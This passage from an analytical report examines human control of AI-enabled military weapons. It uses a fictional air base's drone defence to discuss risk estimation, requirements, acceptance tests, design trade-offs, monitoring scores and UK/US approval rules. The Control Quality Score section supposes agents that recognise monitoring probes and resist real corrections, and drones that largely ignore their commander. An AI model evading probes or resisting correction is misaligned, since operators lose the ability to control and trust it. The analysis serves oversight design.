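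Carlucci and colleagues met an extreme version of these problems when they studied AI developers. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* explains that cyberattack analysts can use a standard list of attack steps and decades of data. Catastrophic loss of control of an advanced AI has no such list and no precedents, and tests of whether a model is inclined to misbehave are still immature. The air base is better off because it can count link failures and time its operators, but it would face the same problem if it replaced the classifier with an AI agent that makes its own plans.

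A reporting programme proposed in the United States in 2026 may provide more data. According to *New AI Incident Reporting Framework Proposed for DOD*, it would let defence staff and contractors report events in which an AI system caused unintended harm or foreseeably could have. Near misses would be especially useful for estimating likelihood because they are much more common than accidents.

### Four ways to rank without good data

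**Numerical estimates** break a failure into steps and multiply their probabilities. Suppose 40 friendly flights a year cross the air base's sector while automatic fire is on. The classifier labels one in 50 as hostile, and the operator misses two-thirds of those errors. That gives 40 × 1/50 × 2/3, or about 0.53 wrong shots a year. If the number of flights and the classifier's error rate could each be three times too high or too low, the true figure could be from one wrong shot in 17 years to nearly five a year. That range is too wide to show that the system is safe. The calculation still shows that halving the number of flights during automatic fire would halve the risk, whichever figure is right.

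**Human reliability analysis** estimates how often people make mistakes in a given task. J. C. Williams published one well-known method, HEART, in 1986. The analyst picks a general type of task with a known error rate, then multiplies that rate by a factor for each condition that makes errors more likely. A quick, routine task has a starting rate of 2%, and a severe shortage of time can multiply it by up to 11. An analyst who judges the shortage at the air base to be half as bad as the worst case applies a multiplier of (11 − 1) × 0.5 + 1 = 6, which raises the error rate to 12%.

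The main weakness for AI is that the person's mistakes may depend on the machine's. An older method from the nuclear industry, THERP, has a formula for errors that depend on an earlier error. If a person would normally fail with probability *p*, high dependence raises this to (1 + *p*)/2. An operator with a normal error rate of 2% would then miss 51% of the classifier's errors. The formula was meant for two human tasks, so using it for a person and a classifier is a guess, but probably a better one than assuming no dependence. Trials with deliberately inserted classifier errors would give a better estimate.

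**Expert elicitation** is a structured way to collect informed guesses. In Roger Cooke's method, experts give ranges for the unknown quantities and for others that the organiser can check. The organiser then gives more weight to experts whose ranges for the checkable quantities were accurate and narrow. At the air base, each expert might estimate how many times the link dropped in last month's exercises. An expert whose 90% ranges contain the right answer only half the time is overconfident, and the team would know to distrust their other estimates. But an expert who is good at predicting link failures may be no better than anyone else at predicting a new form of enemy deception.

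**Ranking by severity alone** avoids the likelihood problem, and it suits cases where an enemy can choose which weakness to attack. But if severity measures only whether someone could die, the three main failures at the air base tie, and the method can't rank them. A finer measure would include Scharre's damage potential. A late veto leads to one wrong shot, but a classifier fault combined with a lost link could empty the launcher, so that combination should rank higher.

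These methods work best on different parts of the problem. The team could rank by severity first, use trials and human reliability analysis for the operator's part, and ask experts only about what nobody can measure. It should also look for failures that are certain under known conditions. In the earlier time budget, an operator who needs four seconds per check is always too late to veto the third of three simultaneous tracks. The team would then only need to estimate how often three tracks appear together and one of them is friendly, and the base's radar records could help with that.

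### Agreement between raters

A ranking is of little use if it depends mainly on who did the scoring. In *Further thoughts on the utility of risk matrices*, Ball and Watt (2013) found that different assessors gave vastly different ratings to the same hazards in public leisure activities, including travel. The ratings remained widely scattered even after long reflection, and Ball and Watt traced much of the scatter to differences in beliefs and worldview. Leisure hazards are not a close match for military ones, but they are familiar and well documented, so assessors who disagree about them are unlikely to agree more easily about a new AI system.

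Trained specialists do somewhat better when they estimate error rates for a defined task. In a 1997 study led by the human factors specialist Barry Kirwan, 30 British assessors used three methods of human reliability analysis to estimate error rates that the researchers already knew. About 72% of the estimates were within a factor of ten of the true value. If the true rate were one in 100, such an estimate could be anywhere from one in ten to one in 1,000, a range that would cover three rows of the US risk matrix.

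Small disagreements also grow when a team multiplies scores. The dropped link had scores of 9, 2 and 5, which gave a product of 90. Lowering every score by one point gives 32, and raising every score by one point gives 180. Two careful people could easily differ by that much, and the failure might move from the bottom of the list to near the top.

Readers may misunderstand a matrix even when the raters agree. *How People Understand Risk Matrices* reports two online experiments with 2,699 participants in total. The matrices did not always communicate risks better than plain text. When the scales rose in unequal steps, labels showing this helped people understand them.

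The meaning of the labels in a risk matrix can also vary between offices. The US Air Force's Arnold Engineering Development Complex, a test centre, uses Low for risks that the US standard rates either Medium or Low. For example, the standard rates an "improbable" failure that could kill someone as Medium, but the centre rates it as Low. Anyone comparing risk registers from two organisations therefore has to check first how each one defines its ratings.

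The air base's team could reduce these problems by having at least two people score each failure separately before discussing it. If one scores the occurrence of a wrong label as 2 and the other scores it as 7, the reason for the difference is more useful to record than the average. One of them may know, for example, that the classifier's training data contained almost no helicopters at night, a fact that belongs in the risk register.

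## Requirements, design changes and measures of control

To fix a failure that has been ranked, someone has to turn it into a requirement, a statement of what the system must do that engineers can build to and testers can check. Boardman and McNeish use a definition in which a requirement must be unambiguous, testable or measurable, and necessary for people to accept the product. "The operator must stay in control" does not meet this definition because, although it is necessary, it cannot be tested.

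### The draft NATO requirements

The NATO group HFM-330 drafted example requirements for each of the six dimensions of human control. The middle column abridges them, and the last column adds invented values for the fictional air base:

| Dimension | The system shall provide trained people with | Possible value at the air base |
|---|---|---|
| **Freedom of choice** | [sufficient freedom of choice] to change its behaviour | On every open track, the operator can veto, hold for ten seconds or fire at once |
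| **Ability to affect the system** | [sufficient functionality] to change its behaviour, and a way to limit its effects, for example by time, area or permitted action | A veto takes effect within one second; the commander can close any sector |
| **Time** | [sufficient time] to understand the situation and the system, predict, decide and act | Time to check every open track in 99% of engagements |
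| **Understanding of the situation** | information for a [sufficiently accurate] picture of the present, and of the likely future while the system acts unsupervised | The operator can place 19 of 20 friendly flights from memory |
| **Understanding of the system** | information for a [sufficiently accurate] understanding of its state | The operator can name the sensors behind 19 of 20 labels |
| **Ability to predict** | information to predict its behaviour with [sufficient accuracy], and suitable training environments | The operator correctly predicts the launcher's response to 19 of 20 simulated faults |

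Each project has to analyse its own system, replace the bracketed words with measurable values and choose an acceptance test. The test will usually involve trained users in a simulator or in the field.

A requirement for time must specify a number of seconds or a success rate. Requirements for understanding are harder to specify, because the project must first decide what counts as understanding. One established technique for measuring it, which the human factors researcher Mica Endsley developed in the 1980s, is to freeze a simulation without warning, blank the screens and ask the operator where everything is.

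The drafts for understanding and prediction mainly require the system to provide information. A supplier could meet that wording by displaying accurate data that operators have no time to read, so the value should describe what the operator knows. The words "appropriately trained" are as vague as "sufficient" but are not in brackets. If operators fail the test, the supplier can blame their training, so the project should name the course they must have passed.

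Boardman and McNeish present these requirements as a way to make a system technically capable of supporting human control. Staffing, orders and working habits determine whether people exercise that control.

### A number for the late veto

The earlier time budget for the late veto, 4*k* + 3 seconds for *k* open tracks, used averages. Two tracks need 11 seconds by that formula, so they appear to fit into the 12-second countdown.

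In practice, the length of a check varies. Suppose it averages four seconds, with a standard deviation of one second. The total for two checks then has a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.4 seconds, so the spare second is only about 0.7 standard deviations. If the times are normally distributed, the second veto arrives too late in about 24% of engagements.

To be on time in 99% of cases, the operator needs a margin of 2.33 standard deviations. The countdown *W* then has to last at least

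*W* = 4*k* + 3 + 2.33√*k*

seconds. Rounded up, that gives 10 seconds for one track, 15 for two, 20 for three and 33 for six. The present countdown is long enough for one track.

A suitable requirement would be: "For any number of simultaneous countdowns the system allows, a trained operator shall be able to check every track, and a veto shall take effect before the launcher passes its point of no return, in at least 99% of engagements." This wording leaves engineers free to limit the number of tracks or lengthen the countdown. It also accounts for delays on the link, because the veto must take effect before the point of no return.

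The base has to justify the 99% figure. The flight numbers and error rate used earlier imply 0.8 mislabelled friendly flights a year. If each appears together with one other track and 24% of vetoes are late, lateness alone causes a wrong shot about every five years. If 1% are late, it causes one every 125 years. A commander can weigh those figures against the drawbacks of a slower defence.

### An acceptance test

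The test needs operators who have passed the normal course and did not help to design the system. They should use the real console software in a simulator, with the longest link delay that the specification permits. They should have their usual distractions, such as radio calls and log-keeping, and some runs should take place late in a shift. In each run, one open track, at a random place in the queue, is a friendly aircraft that the classifier has labelled hostile.

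A run fails if the operator cannot finish checking the friendly track and have a veto take effect in time. To show with 95% confidence that at most 1% of engagements fail, the base needs 299 independent runs without a failure, or 473 with no more than one. An operator who vetoes everything would pass easily, so the test needs a second pass mark, such as operators vetoing no more than 5% of the shots at attacking drones.

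Sometimes an operator will check the friendly aircraft in time and still judge it hostile. This error falls under a requirement for understanding, because a longer countdown would not have saved the aircraft.

Twelve operators with 25 runs each would make 300 runs, but runs by the same operator would not be fully independent. Three late vetoes would be 1% of all runs, or 12% of one operator's runs if the same person made all three. The base should therefore look at each operator's results as well as the total.

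The test also makes friendly aircraft far too common. Operators who meet one in every run will look for it, while operators on a real night shift may not have seen one for months. But even at one friendly track every two hours, 300 runs would take 600 hours. A reasonable compromise is to use the crowded test to measure timing and a smaller, slower one to measure attention.

Boardman and McNeish also want assessments to cover the system as part of a wider set of systems, because people may keep control of each system and still lose control of the whole set. Some runs should therefore include interceptors from a neighbouring base.

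### Design options and their cost in defence

Suppose six drones approach the base together at 30 metres per second. The table shows how far they fly before the last interceptor launches, if the design meets the 99% requirement:

| Design change | Countdown | Last launch | Distance flown |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (fails the requirement) | 12 s | 12 s | 360 m |
| At most two countdowns at once | 15 s | 45 s | 1,350 m |
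| Longer countdown for all six | 33 s | 33 s | 990 m |
| No firing without approval | None | About 27 s | 810 m |
| Limits that exempt four of the six tracks from checks | 15 s for the other two | 15 s | 450 m |
| Second operator | 20 s | 20 s | 600 m |

**Fewer simultaneous tracks** is the simplest change to build, but it lets the last drones come closest because the system deals with the six in three pairs. An attacker who learns the limit will send larger groups.

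A longer countdown delays every shot, including the one at the nearest drone. If the radar first detects the raid at 900 metres, the drones arrive before any interceptor launches.

**Requiring approval** is faster than the longer countdown, because the launcher can fire at each track as soon as the operator has checked it. The first interceptor launches after about seven seconds. This measure needs no safety margin, because a slow check delays a shot instead of letting an unchecked one go ahead. However, the base has no defence if the operator collapses or an enemy jams the link, and approval can turn into nominal control.

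**Tighter limits set in advance** might allow automatic fire only below 100 metres and only over ground closed to friendly aircraft. Four of the six drones in the table fly in this zone. The requirement would need an exception for the zone, backed by evidence that friendly aircraft stay out of it. The base would lose the use of that airspace, and an enemy who learns the limits could fly just above 100 metres, which would put all six tracks back in the operator's queue.

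Limits of this kind depend on how well people can foresee events. In *Team Design Patterns for Meaningful Human Control in Responsible Military Artificial Intelligence*, Van Diggelen, Boshuijzen-van Burken and Abbass (2025) argue that control in advance works only in predictable surroundings. Their example of success is the Harpy, an Israeli weapon that can search for an enemy radar for up to two hours without human intervention, so the user has to predict only two hours ahead. In their example of failure, a person plans a drone's route to avoid sacred buildings, but the drone meets an unexpected funeral procession.

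Restricting automatic fire to a set zone does little to protect people who have to work inside that zone. *A Socio-Technical Feedback Loop for Responsible Military AI Life-Cycles*, by Heijnen, Schoonderwoerd and colleagues, describes an imagined base in a city where rapid-fire guns protect the gate against car bombs. The guns can fire automatically inside a set zone, but the site is so cramped that the base's own staff cannot always stay out of it.

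**A second operator** makes the defence faster than a longer countdown alone, but requires more staff. Filling one extra post for all 168 hours of the week takes more than four people working 40 hours each, before allowing for leave and sickness. Van Diggelen and colleagues point out that when several people share control, each may have only part of the picture, but the group must have all of it. The console should assign each track to one operator; otherwise, both may check the same track and leave another unchecked. If both read the same fused display, the second operator adds checking time but very little independent judgement.

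Combining two changes works better here than any single change. Suppose automatic fire stays on inside the closed zone and every track outside it needs approval. With four drones inside the zone and two outside, the operator can approve both shots by about 11 seconds, and the last of the six interceptors launches after 12 seconds, no later than under the current design. The weakness is that an enemy who flies outside the zone and jams the link would meet no defence.

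### Dividing tasks between people and machines

Each of these options divides the work differently between the operator, the commander and the software. TNO, a Dutch research organisation, has a design framework for making that division. In van Diggelen's 2023 version, people make every decision that affects human values, such as life, safety or privacy, though machines may carry out those decisions.

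The division can also give people an impossible task. A car that suddenly hands control to its driver in dangerous traffic follows the rule but leaves the driver no time to act. The line between making a decision and carrying it out is also unclear. A guided torpedo carries out a decision that the crew made at launch. A vessel that attacks whatever it classifies as a threat has much more freedom to interpret its orders. The air base's software is closer to the vessel, since the commander decides to shoot at hostile drones but the classifier determines what counts as a hostile drone.

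The framework has phases of analysis, design and evaluation, which a team repeats as it learns more:

- **Analysis** covers the technology, the setting and tasks, and the moral risks. The team writes scenarios, including some in which things go wrong, and looks for the moments when values conflict.
- **Design** can restrict where people use the system, improve how people and machines work together, or give the machine its own model of morality. As an example of restricted use, van Diggelen cites Goalkeeper, a naval gun whose crews use its autonomous mode only in open water against fast incoming missiles.
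- **Evaluation** measures whether people feel in control, whether they have the expertise, time and awareness to decide well, and whether the team's behaviour matches their values.

For the design phase, TNO uses *team design patterns*, which are reusable ways for people and machines to share a task. In one pattern, the machine works alone until a person watching it sees a moral problem and takes over. In another, the person makes the moral decision beforehand, for instance by forbidding a drone to fly low over civilians. A variant adds a human decision at the last moment.

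In a further pattern, the machine detects morally sensitive situations and hands the decision to a person. At the air base, this would let the operator see only the doubtful tracks, provided the classifier could detect its own uncertainty. The operator would never see a helicopter that the classifier labels hostile with 97% confidence, although a person is most needed in that case.

Van Diggelen acknowledges that the patterns do not guarantee control. Someone still has to make sure that a handover does not surprise the operator.

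Heijnen and colleagues list 15 methods for keeping such systems in line with human values and classify them by the time between the act of control and its effect. Eleven, including choosing training data and training soldiers, take more than a day to have an effect. Only remote operation and automation that adapts to the operator's workload can take effect in under ten seconds. For a defence as fast as the air base's, people must therefore do most of the work of control before the raid.

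Adaptive automation also involves a trade-off as the number of tracks rises. Requiring more approvals slows the defence during the heaviest raids, but requiring fewer approvals takes control away from the operator when mistakes are most likely.

### Experiments that measured control

Few published experiments measure human control directly, and the ones from TNO are small. Van Diggelen reports a test in which eight soldiers walked on a treadmill through a virtual town where there had been an explosion in a block of flats. They worked with unarmed, dog-shaped robots that helped find victims. At times, a robot was out of sight or had lost its connection. The researchers asked the soldiers how much control they felt they had, and held a workshop on their values a week later.

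Some of the soldiers said control was important but should not require them to approve many of the robot's activities. They felt less in control when a robot was out of sight and they did not know what it was doing. They also found it hard to tell whether a robot in view was friendly. The team turned these comments into requirements for the next design, including a limit on communication load.

The test shows how early user trials can produce requirements, but it had no comparison group and mainly measured how users felt. People can feel more or less in control of a system than they actually are.

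*Moral Decision Making in Human-Agent Teams* (Van der Waa, Verdult and colleagues, 2021) compared three of the patterns, which gave an artificial agent different amounts of autonomy. Health care professionals used them in a simulated medical triage task under time pressure. They felt in control when the consequences of a decision appeared quickly, but less in control and less responsible when the consequences came much later. Limits set in advance could have the same effect, since a commander who sets them in the morning may feel little responsibility for a shot fired that evening.

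The participants also made little use of the agent's explanations during the task, though they said afterwards that the explanations were useful. It is therefore doubtful that an explanation panel would help the operator at the air base catch the wrong label, since the operator has only seconds.

*Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of AI advisers in military ethical decisions, reports that most earlier work on how machines influence moral choices used brief interactions and either-or dilemmas. An acceptance test is also brief, so it can show what an operator does in the first week but not after two years with a classifier that is nearly always right. The base would therefore have to repeat the test.

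### The Control Quality Score

An acceptance test measures control before use. Sahoo proposes to measure it continuously during a mission, with a *Control Quality Score* for military AI agents. The score combines six measures, one for each of Sahoo's six agent failures. Each runs from 0 (no control) to 1 (full control):

| Measure | How Sahoo calculates it | Alert below |
|---|---|---|
| **Interpretive alignment** | 1 minus the average difference between what operators meant and what the agent understood | 0.7 |
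| **Correction impact** | The actual change after a correction as a share of the intended change, divided by a target and capped at 1 | 0.6 |
| **Epistemic alignment** | 1 minus the largest gap between the agent's confidence and the operator's on any key judgement, as a share of the maximum allowed | 0.6 |
| **Irreversibility remaining** | The unspent share of a budget for actions that nobody can undo | 0.3 |
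| **Synchronisation freshness** | 1 minus the time since the operator and agent last compared notes, as a share of the maximum allowed | 0.5 |
| **Swarm coherence** | The share of agents that respond correctly and behave as ordered | 0.7 |

The monitoring system checks whether agents still respond to correction by sending *probes*, which are small, harmless corrections that look like ordinary commands. An agent that could recognise the probes might obey them but resist real corrections.

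The lowest of the six measures sets the overall score, which determines what the agents may do:

| Score | Level | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Above 0.8 | Normal | The mission continues |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | Elevated monitoring | More checkpoints and probes |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | Restricted autonomy | Reversible actions only |
| 0.2 to 0.4 | Minimal autonomy | Agents hold position and protect themselves; a person authorises each action |
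| Below 0.2 | Safe state | Agents return to base, hold position or power down |

Software outside the agent enforces the restrictions, so the agent cannot argue its way around them.

The lowest-value rule makes a large difference when one measure scores far below the others. If five measures score 0.9 and the sixth scores 0.2, the average is about 0.78, and the mission would continue under elevated monitoring. Under the lowest-value rule, the overall score is 0.2, which leaves the agents with minimal autonomy. If the 0.2 is for correction impact, the agents are barely responding to their commander, and high scores on the other five measures do not compensate for that.

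Under this rule, one faulty sensor can halt a mission, and so can an enemy who spoils a single measure. Sahoo calls such an attack *denial of governance* and suggests hiding the thresholds and varying them at random. That would confuse the enemy, but it would also make it harder for commanders to predict when their own drones will stop.

Sahoo applies the score to the invented surveillance mission described earlier, in which eight drones watch a river crossing. The score starts at 0.92. After 23 minutes an enemy feeds in false sensor data, three drones come to believe in a target that the operator has not endorsed, and the score falls to 0.64. At 28 minutes the commander's correction has little effect on one drone, and the score falls to 0.58, which restricts all eight to reversible actions. The commander then resets that drone's beliefs about the target, and the score recovers to 0.71 at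 33 minutes and 0.86 at 45 minutes.

Sahoo chose the thresholds and invented the scenario's values, and says that the measures still need calibration against real data. In the scenario, for example, only 40% of the drone's behaviour was corrected, against a target of 60%, which gives a correction score of 0.67. This is above the alert level of 0.6, so a drone that largely ignored its commander would not have set off the alert meant for that failure. The scenario's score fell to 0.58 because of the gap in beliefs.

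The score would have been 0.58 even if every drone had obeyed the correction perfectly, so, contrary to Sahoo's claim, the lowest-value rule did not capture the compound effect of the two problems.

The freshness measure has a different fault in that it would trigger elevated monitoring before each scheduled checkpoint, even with nothing wrong. It falls to 0.85 eight minutes after a checkpoint, and at that rate it drops below the 0.8 threshold after about 11 minutes, four minutes before the next checkpoint is due.

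These faults can be fixed, and scoring control by degrees is still more useful than recording that a person is "on the loop". But none of the six measures covers the operator's time, which is the most important quantity for the air base, so a launcher with six countdowns and one operator could score 1.

### Meeting the measure without control

Any measure of control is a proxy, so people or software may satisfy it even when control is absent. A common candidate is the *override rate*, the share of the machine's proposals that operators reject. It is easy to collect because the console already logs every rejection, and a rate of zero may be a sign that nobody is checking.

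The override rate does not measure whether operators veto the right shots. Suppose the system proposes 1,000 shots, of which 20 are at friendly aircraft. An operator who vetoes exactly those 20 has an override rate of 2%, and so does one who vetoes 20 shots at random and stops an average of 0.4 shots at friendly aircraft. If the base sets a minimum rate, the second operator can meet it without looking at the screen, and a careful operator with a good classifier may have to veto correct shots to reach it.

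Sahoo's score has similar weaknesses. An operator who adopts the agent's confidence in every judgement gets a perfect score for epistemic alignment, so the measure rewards automation bias. The irreversibility measure can improve when a commander allows more irreversible actions. In the river scenario it is 0.71 after 33 minutes. Because actions already taken cannot be undone, the overall score could reach 0.86 only if the commander replenished the budget or more than doubled it, which would give nobody more control over the drones.

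Verdiesen (2024), in *Comprehensive Human Oversight over Autonomous Weapon Systems*, notes that the necessary level of control is hard to quantify. Verdiesen prefers to focus on human oversight, which includes the institutions around a weapon, partly on the grounds that nobody can intervene once an autonomous weapon has been launched. That claim is too general, since the air base's operator can intervene for most of the countdown. But it is a good reason to review every shot afterwards, including the correct ones, and ask whether the operator could have stopped it.

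The objection rules out the override rate as a measure on its own. It applies much less to a test that includes known errors and counts both the wrong shots an operator stops and the correct shots the operator lets through. To do well on both, the operator has to tell friend from foe in time, which is most of what the base needs from the veto. Airport security services already do something similar when they insert fake images of weapons into the X-ray pictures their staff inspect.

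At the air base, a false track on a live console could distract the operator from a real attack, so this kind of testing should be done mainly in the simulator. Operators will also learn to recognise errors they have seen before, so testers have to keep changing the errors and should add each new mistake the classifier makes in service.

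## Acquisition decisions and the acceptance of risk

Requirements and measures of control protect people only if someone with authority acts on them. That authority passes from one official to the next during a purchase, and each official usually has fewer choices than the one before.

### The risk register during a purchase

Stages and job titles vary between countries, but a risk register for the fictional air base would pass through roughly these hands:

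| Stage | Main reader | What the reader can decide | Example at the air base |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Concept** | Sponsor of the purchase | Whether to use AI, and for which task | Automatic fire, or advice only |
| **Requirements** | Requirements manager, with operators | What the system must do and how testers will check it | Vetoes in time in 99% of engagements |
| **Contract** | Contracting officer | What evidence, data and access the supplier owes | A right to test each new classifier before installing it |
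| **Test** | Test director | Whether the evidence is good enough | 299 runs without a late veto |
| **Legal review** | Military lawyers | Whether use would be lawful, and on what conditions | No automatic fire while civilian flights use the sector |
| **Approval to field** | The authority for that level of risk | Field, restrict, change or reject the system | Accept or refuse the risk from jamming |
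| **Reassessment** | The authority for systems in service | Continue, restrict or withdraw | A retrained classifier arrives |

At the concept stage, changing the system from automatic fire to advice only requires editing a document. By the time the system is approved for fielding, the base has launchers, trained crews and a signed contract, so the change is harder to make. If analysts find at the concept stage that the operator's veto would come too late, the system may be given a longer-range radar to allow more time. The same finding at the fielding approval will probably lead only to an instruction in the manual to act quickly.

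The legal review has its own basis in Article 36 of the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions (1977). The article requires a state that acquires a new weapon, means or method of warfare to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The UK is a party to the protocol. The United States is not, but its policy requires legal reviews when it buys or modifies autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons.

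Lawyers read the register differently from safety engineers because their review concerns the weapon's expected use. They may care little about a connector that fails once in ten years, but they care a great deal about a classifier that regularly confuses rescue helicopters with drones, even if the operator catches most of its errors. If they approve the system on a condition, someone has to pass that condition to the commander who turns on automatic fire, so it belongs in the register as a countermeasure with an owner.

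### British approvals under JSP 936

The UK Ministry of Defence's policy is JSP 936 Part 1, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024). It covers AI from personnel software to weapons and explicitly includes tools that help staff develop courses of action. A project must assess its ethical risks at the start and again when a material change alters the overall risk. The ministry provides the question toolkit described earlier for the first assessment.

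Each use of AI receives one rating, which combines impact and likelihood and determines who has to approve it:

| Rating | Who approves |
|---|---|
| **Critical or severe** | The Second Permanent Under Secretary, one of the ministry's most senior civil servants, or ministers by exception |
| **Major** | A defence-wide body, such as the committee that approves investments |
| **Moderate or minor** | The organisation that runs the project, such as the Army, which may delegate the decision |

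The rating reflects residual risk and assumes that the countermeasures are in place and working as intended. For human control, this assumption is a serious weakness. If the air base's team lists the veto as a countermeasure, the risk of shooting down a helicopter might drop from critical to moderate, even though the analysis found the veto unreliable. A single service could then accept the risk without a decision from the top of the ministry. The US software ratings described earlier have a similar flaw. An assessor could object to counting the veto by citing another part of the policy, which requires projects to demonstrate performance with a level of confidence that matches the risk of failure. On that reading, the veto would not count until it had passed an acceptance test.

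Every major defence organisation must appoint a Responsible AI Senior Officer, who makes sure that its AI projects have proper ethical assurance. Anyone in charge of a medium- or high-risk project must inform this officer. When a system moves from development into use, the receiving organisation's officer must understand and accept its risk, so a developer should not be able to leave the lost-link problem for the air base to discover. Each organisation's board sends the Second Permanent Under Secretary an annual statement of ethical assurance, backed by evidence that auditors can check. If a system in service behaves outside acceptable bounds, its users must take it out of use until it has been reviewed at the right level.

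The ministry published this version in November 2024 and promised a review at least every two years, which made one due by November 2026. Its cover note describes the policy as in many respects an "aiming point", because many of the supporting tools were still in development. According to the UK Defence Journal, each major organisation has now appointed its senior officer, a step that appears in the UK Ministry of Defence's *Laying the Groundwork* (2025). These appointments do not show whether any of the officers has stopped a project.

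The Military Aviation Authority (2025), which regulates British military flying, wants a system's safety case to include the risks from AI and to state the uncertainty in any figures. By that standard, the safety case would have to give the full range of the earlier estimate of wrong shots at the air base.

### The American senior review

The main US rules are in the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). Under its definition, a weapon is autonomous if it can choose and attack targets by itself after someone has switched it on, even if an operator is able to override it. The air base's system meets this definition.

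Unless an exemption applies, such a weapon needs approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. The Under Secretary for Policy and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve it both times. The third official is the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering before formal development and the Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment before fielding.

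At the first review, officials verify that the design allows appropriate human judgement, that it accounts for risks to people and objects that are not targets, and that lawyers have completed a preliminary review. At the second, they look for test results from realistic conditions, including enemy countermeasures. They also verify that the final legal review is complete, that someone will monitor the system for changes, and that engineers can reprogram it quickly if it behaves in unintended ways. The directive's definition of failure includes human error, poor interaction between people and machines, and jamming, so nearly everything in the air base's register would be relevant.

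However, the air base's system would probably avoid this review. The directive exempts operator-supervised weapons that defend a staffed installation against equipment such as drones, if the attack is time-critical or comes in overwhelming numbers. A weapon is "operator-supervised" only if its design lets operators intervene and end an engagement before unacceptable damage occurs. The exemption therefore depends on control that the analysis found missing, because the operator cannot reliably intervene in time with six tracks open. The department's purchasing rules should require officials to document why a weapon is exempt, and the register's entry on the late veto is the most important evidence for that decision.

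Exempt weapons still need testing and a legal review. They must also complete engagements within limits consistent with what commanders and operators intend. If they cannot, they must end the engagement or obtain more operator input. A launcher that has lost its link cannot obtain input, which suggests it should cancel the countdown. A contractor could still argue that the commander had already intended the shot.

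In cases of urgent military need, the Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the senior review. Human Rights Watch (2023) calls this a significant loophole and cites a Pentagon spokesperson's reported 2019 statement that no weapon had yet been required to undergo the review. According to Breaking Defense, this could mean either that no proposed weapon had met the criteria or that any that did had received a waiver. The defence act for fiscal year 2026 now requires the department to notify Congress of any waiver, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026). Notification does not block a waiver, but it allows Congress to ask for the reasons.

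### Who accepts the residual risk

A separate US rule, in the department's engineering policy, Instruction 5000.88, assigns the acceptance of safety risks according to their MIL-STD-882 ratings:

| Rating | Who accepts the risk |
|---|---|
| **High** | The acquisition executive, who heads purchasing for a service |
| **Serious** | The program executive officer, who oversees a group of programmes |
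| **Medium or Low** | The programme manager |

A representative of the users must formally agree before anyone accepts a High or Serious risk. A reform that began in November 2025 is replacing program executive officers with portfolio acquisition executives, so programme staff need to check who now holds the authority to accept risk.

Under the earlier ratings, the acquisition executive would decide whether to accept the risks of the late veto and the wrong label, and the program executive officer would decide whether to accept the risk of the dropped link. The base commander could not accept the link's risk alone, although the invented register proposed this.

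Under these rules, the likelihood estimate strongly affects who decides. If the team rates the late veto improbable instead of probable, the risk falls from High to Medium, and the programme manager can accept it. That estimate is often uncertain, and the programme manager is also responsible for cost and schedule. A sensible precaution is to require test results for any reduction in the likelihood estimate, and approval from the official who could accept the risk at its original level.

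### US policy changes in 2026

On 5 June 2026, President Trump signed a national security memorandum to speed up the use of AI in the armed forces and intelligence agencies. It replaced National Security Memorandum 25, according to ExecutiveGov (2026). A month earlier, the department had announced agreements with eight AI companies to deploy their products on its classified networks. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) lists these agreements among the administration's achievements.

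The Associated Press' *Trump Calls for Military to Accelerate Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that the memorandum also acknowledges the need for oversight of autonomous weapons and directs the military to make sure that they respect the chain of command. This requirement is weaker than effective human control, because a launcher that fires under a commander's standing order respects the chain of command even if nobody can stop it.

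Trump also ordered an updated directive on autonomy in weapon systems within 90 days, according to New Kerala's *Trump signs major AI directive for national security framework* (2026). That deadline fell on 3 September. The exemption, reviews and waiver described above come from the 2023 text, so a programme office has to confirm which edition applies before relying on them.

The Senate Armed Services Committee approved provisions on AI and autonomous weapons for the annual defence bill (Arms Control Association, 2026). One, from Senator Mark Kelly, would ensure that people keep authority over the lethal use of force (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026). Negotiators from the two chambers can change or drop such a provision. The committee released their agreed text on 8 December (Senate Armed Services Committee, 2026), but it was still a bill on that date, so Kelly's provision could not yet govern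 purchases.

Section 113 of the negotiated bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), deals with standards for networked, autonomous weapons that protect against small drones. These weapons are very similar to the air base's systems.

### Guidance for buying AI software

US forces buy much of their software, including decision support tools, through the Software Acquisition Pathway, a purchasing route designed for frequent releases. *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?* (Lugo and Davis, 2026) examines whether the pathway's guidance gives a programme office enough information to buy AI.

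The study takes two hypothetical programmes through the planning phase. One combines images, radar and signals intelligence to recommend targets to a person. The other uses conventional software to plan fuel-efficient flights. For each programme, the study rates the guidance on five concerns as "explicit" if it gives a direct instruction, "partial" if it is relevant but too vague to apply consistently, and "absent" if there is none.

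| Concern | Rating for the targeting tool | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| **Data and data rights** | Partial | No minimum standard for recording where data came from or how good the labels are |
| **Testing** | Explicit | The advice on AI is in separate guidance that an office may overlook |
| **Cybersecurity and traceability** | Partial | No required record linking each release to its data and model |
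| **Life-cycle management** | Partial | No standard trigger for retraining or renewed approval |
| **Human oversight** | Partial | No required plan and no fixed point for reviewing it |

Lugo and Davis judged the same guidance generally sufficient for the flight planner. For the targeting tool, the department's principles on responsible AI apply, but the pathway has no fixed step for verifying that the design makes human oversight technically possible. They also warn that an office may treat a changed model as an ordinary software update and skip the checks it needs. They propose a branch of the pathway for AI, with required documents that state when to retrain the model, return to an earlier version or seek new approval.

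One analyst made all the ratings, and the study covered planning documents rather than real purchases. The two programmes differ in stakes as well as technology, which further weakens the comparison. A bad fuel plan is much less likely to kill a civilian than a bad target recommendation, so the gap in human oversight may come mostly from the lethal purpose rather than from AI. A targeting programme with conventional software would have been a better comparison. Patriot's software used fixed rules and its crews still lacked effective control, which suggests the gap is older than machine learning.

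### Claims and evidence

In *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems*, Kapusta, Jin and colleagues (2025), most of whom work in the Pentagon's AI office, propose a way to connect risk analysis with the approval of a system. A project team states what must be true of the system, then builds an *assurance case*, a structured argument, with evidence, that each claim holds. The main claim is that the system, within its defined scope, will do what its users need without unacceptable risk throughout its life.

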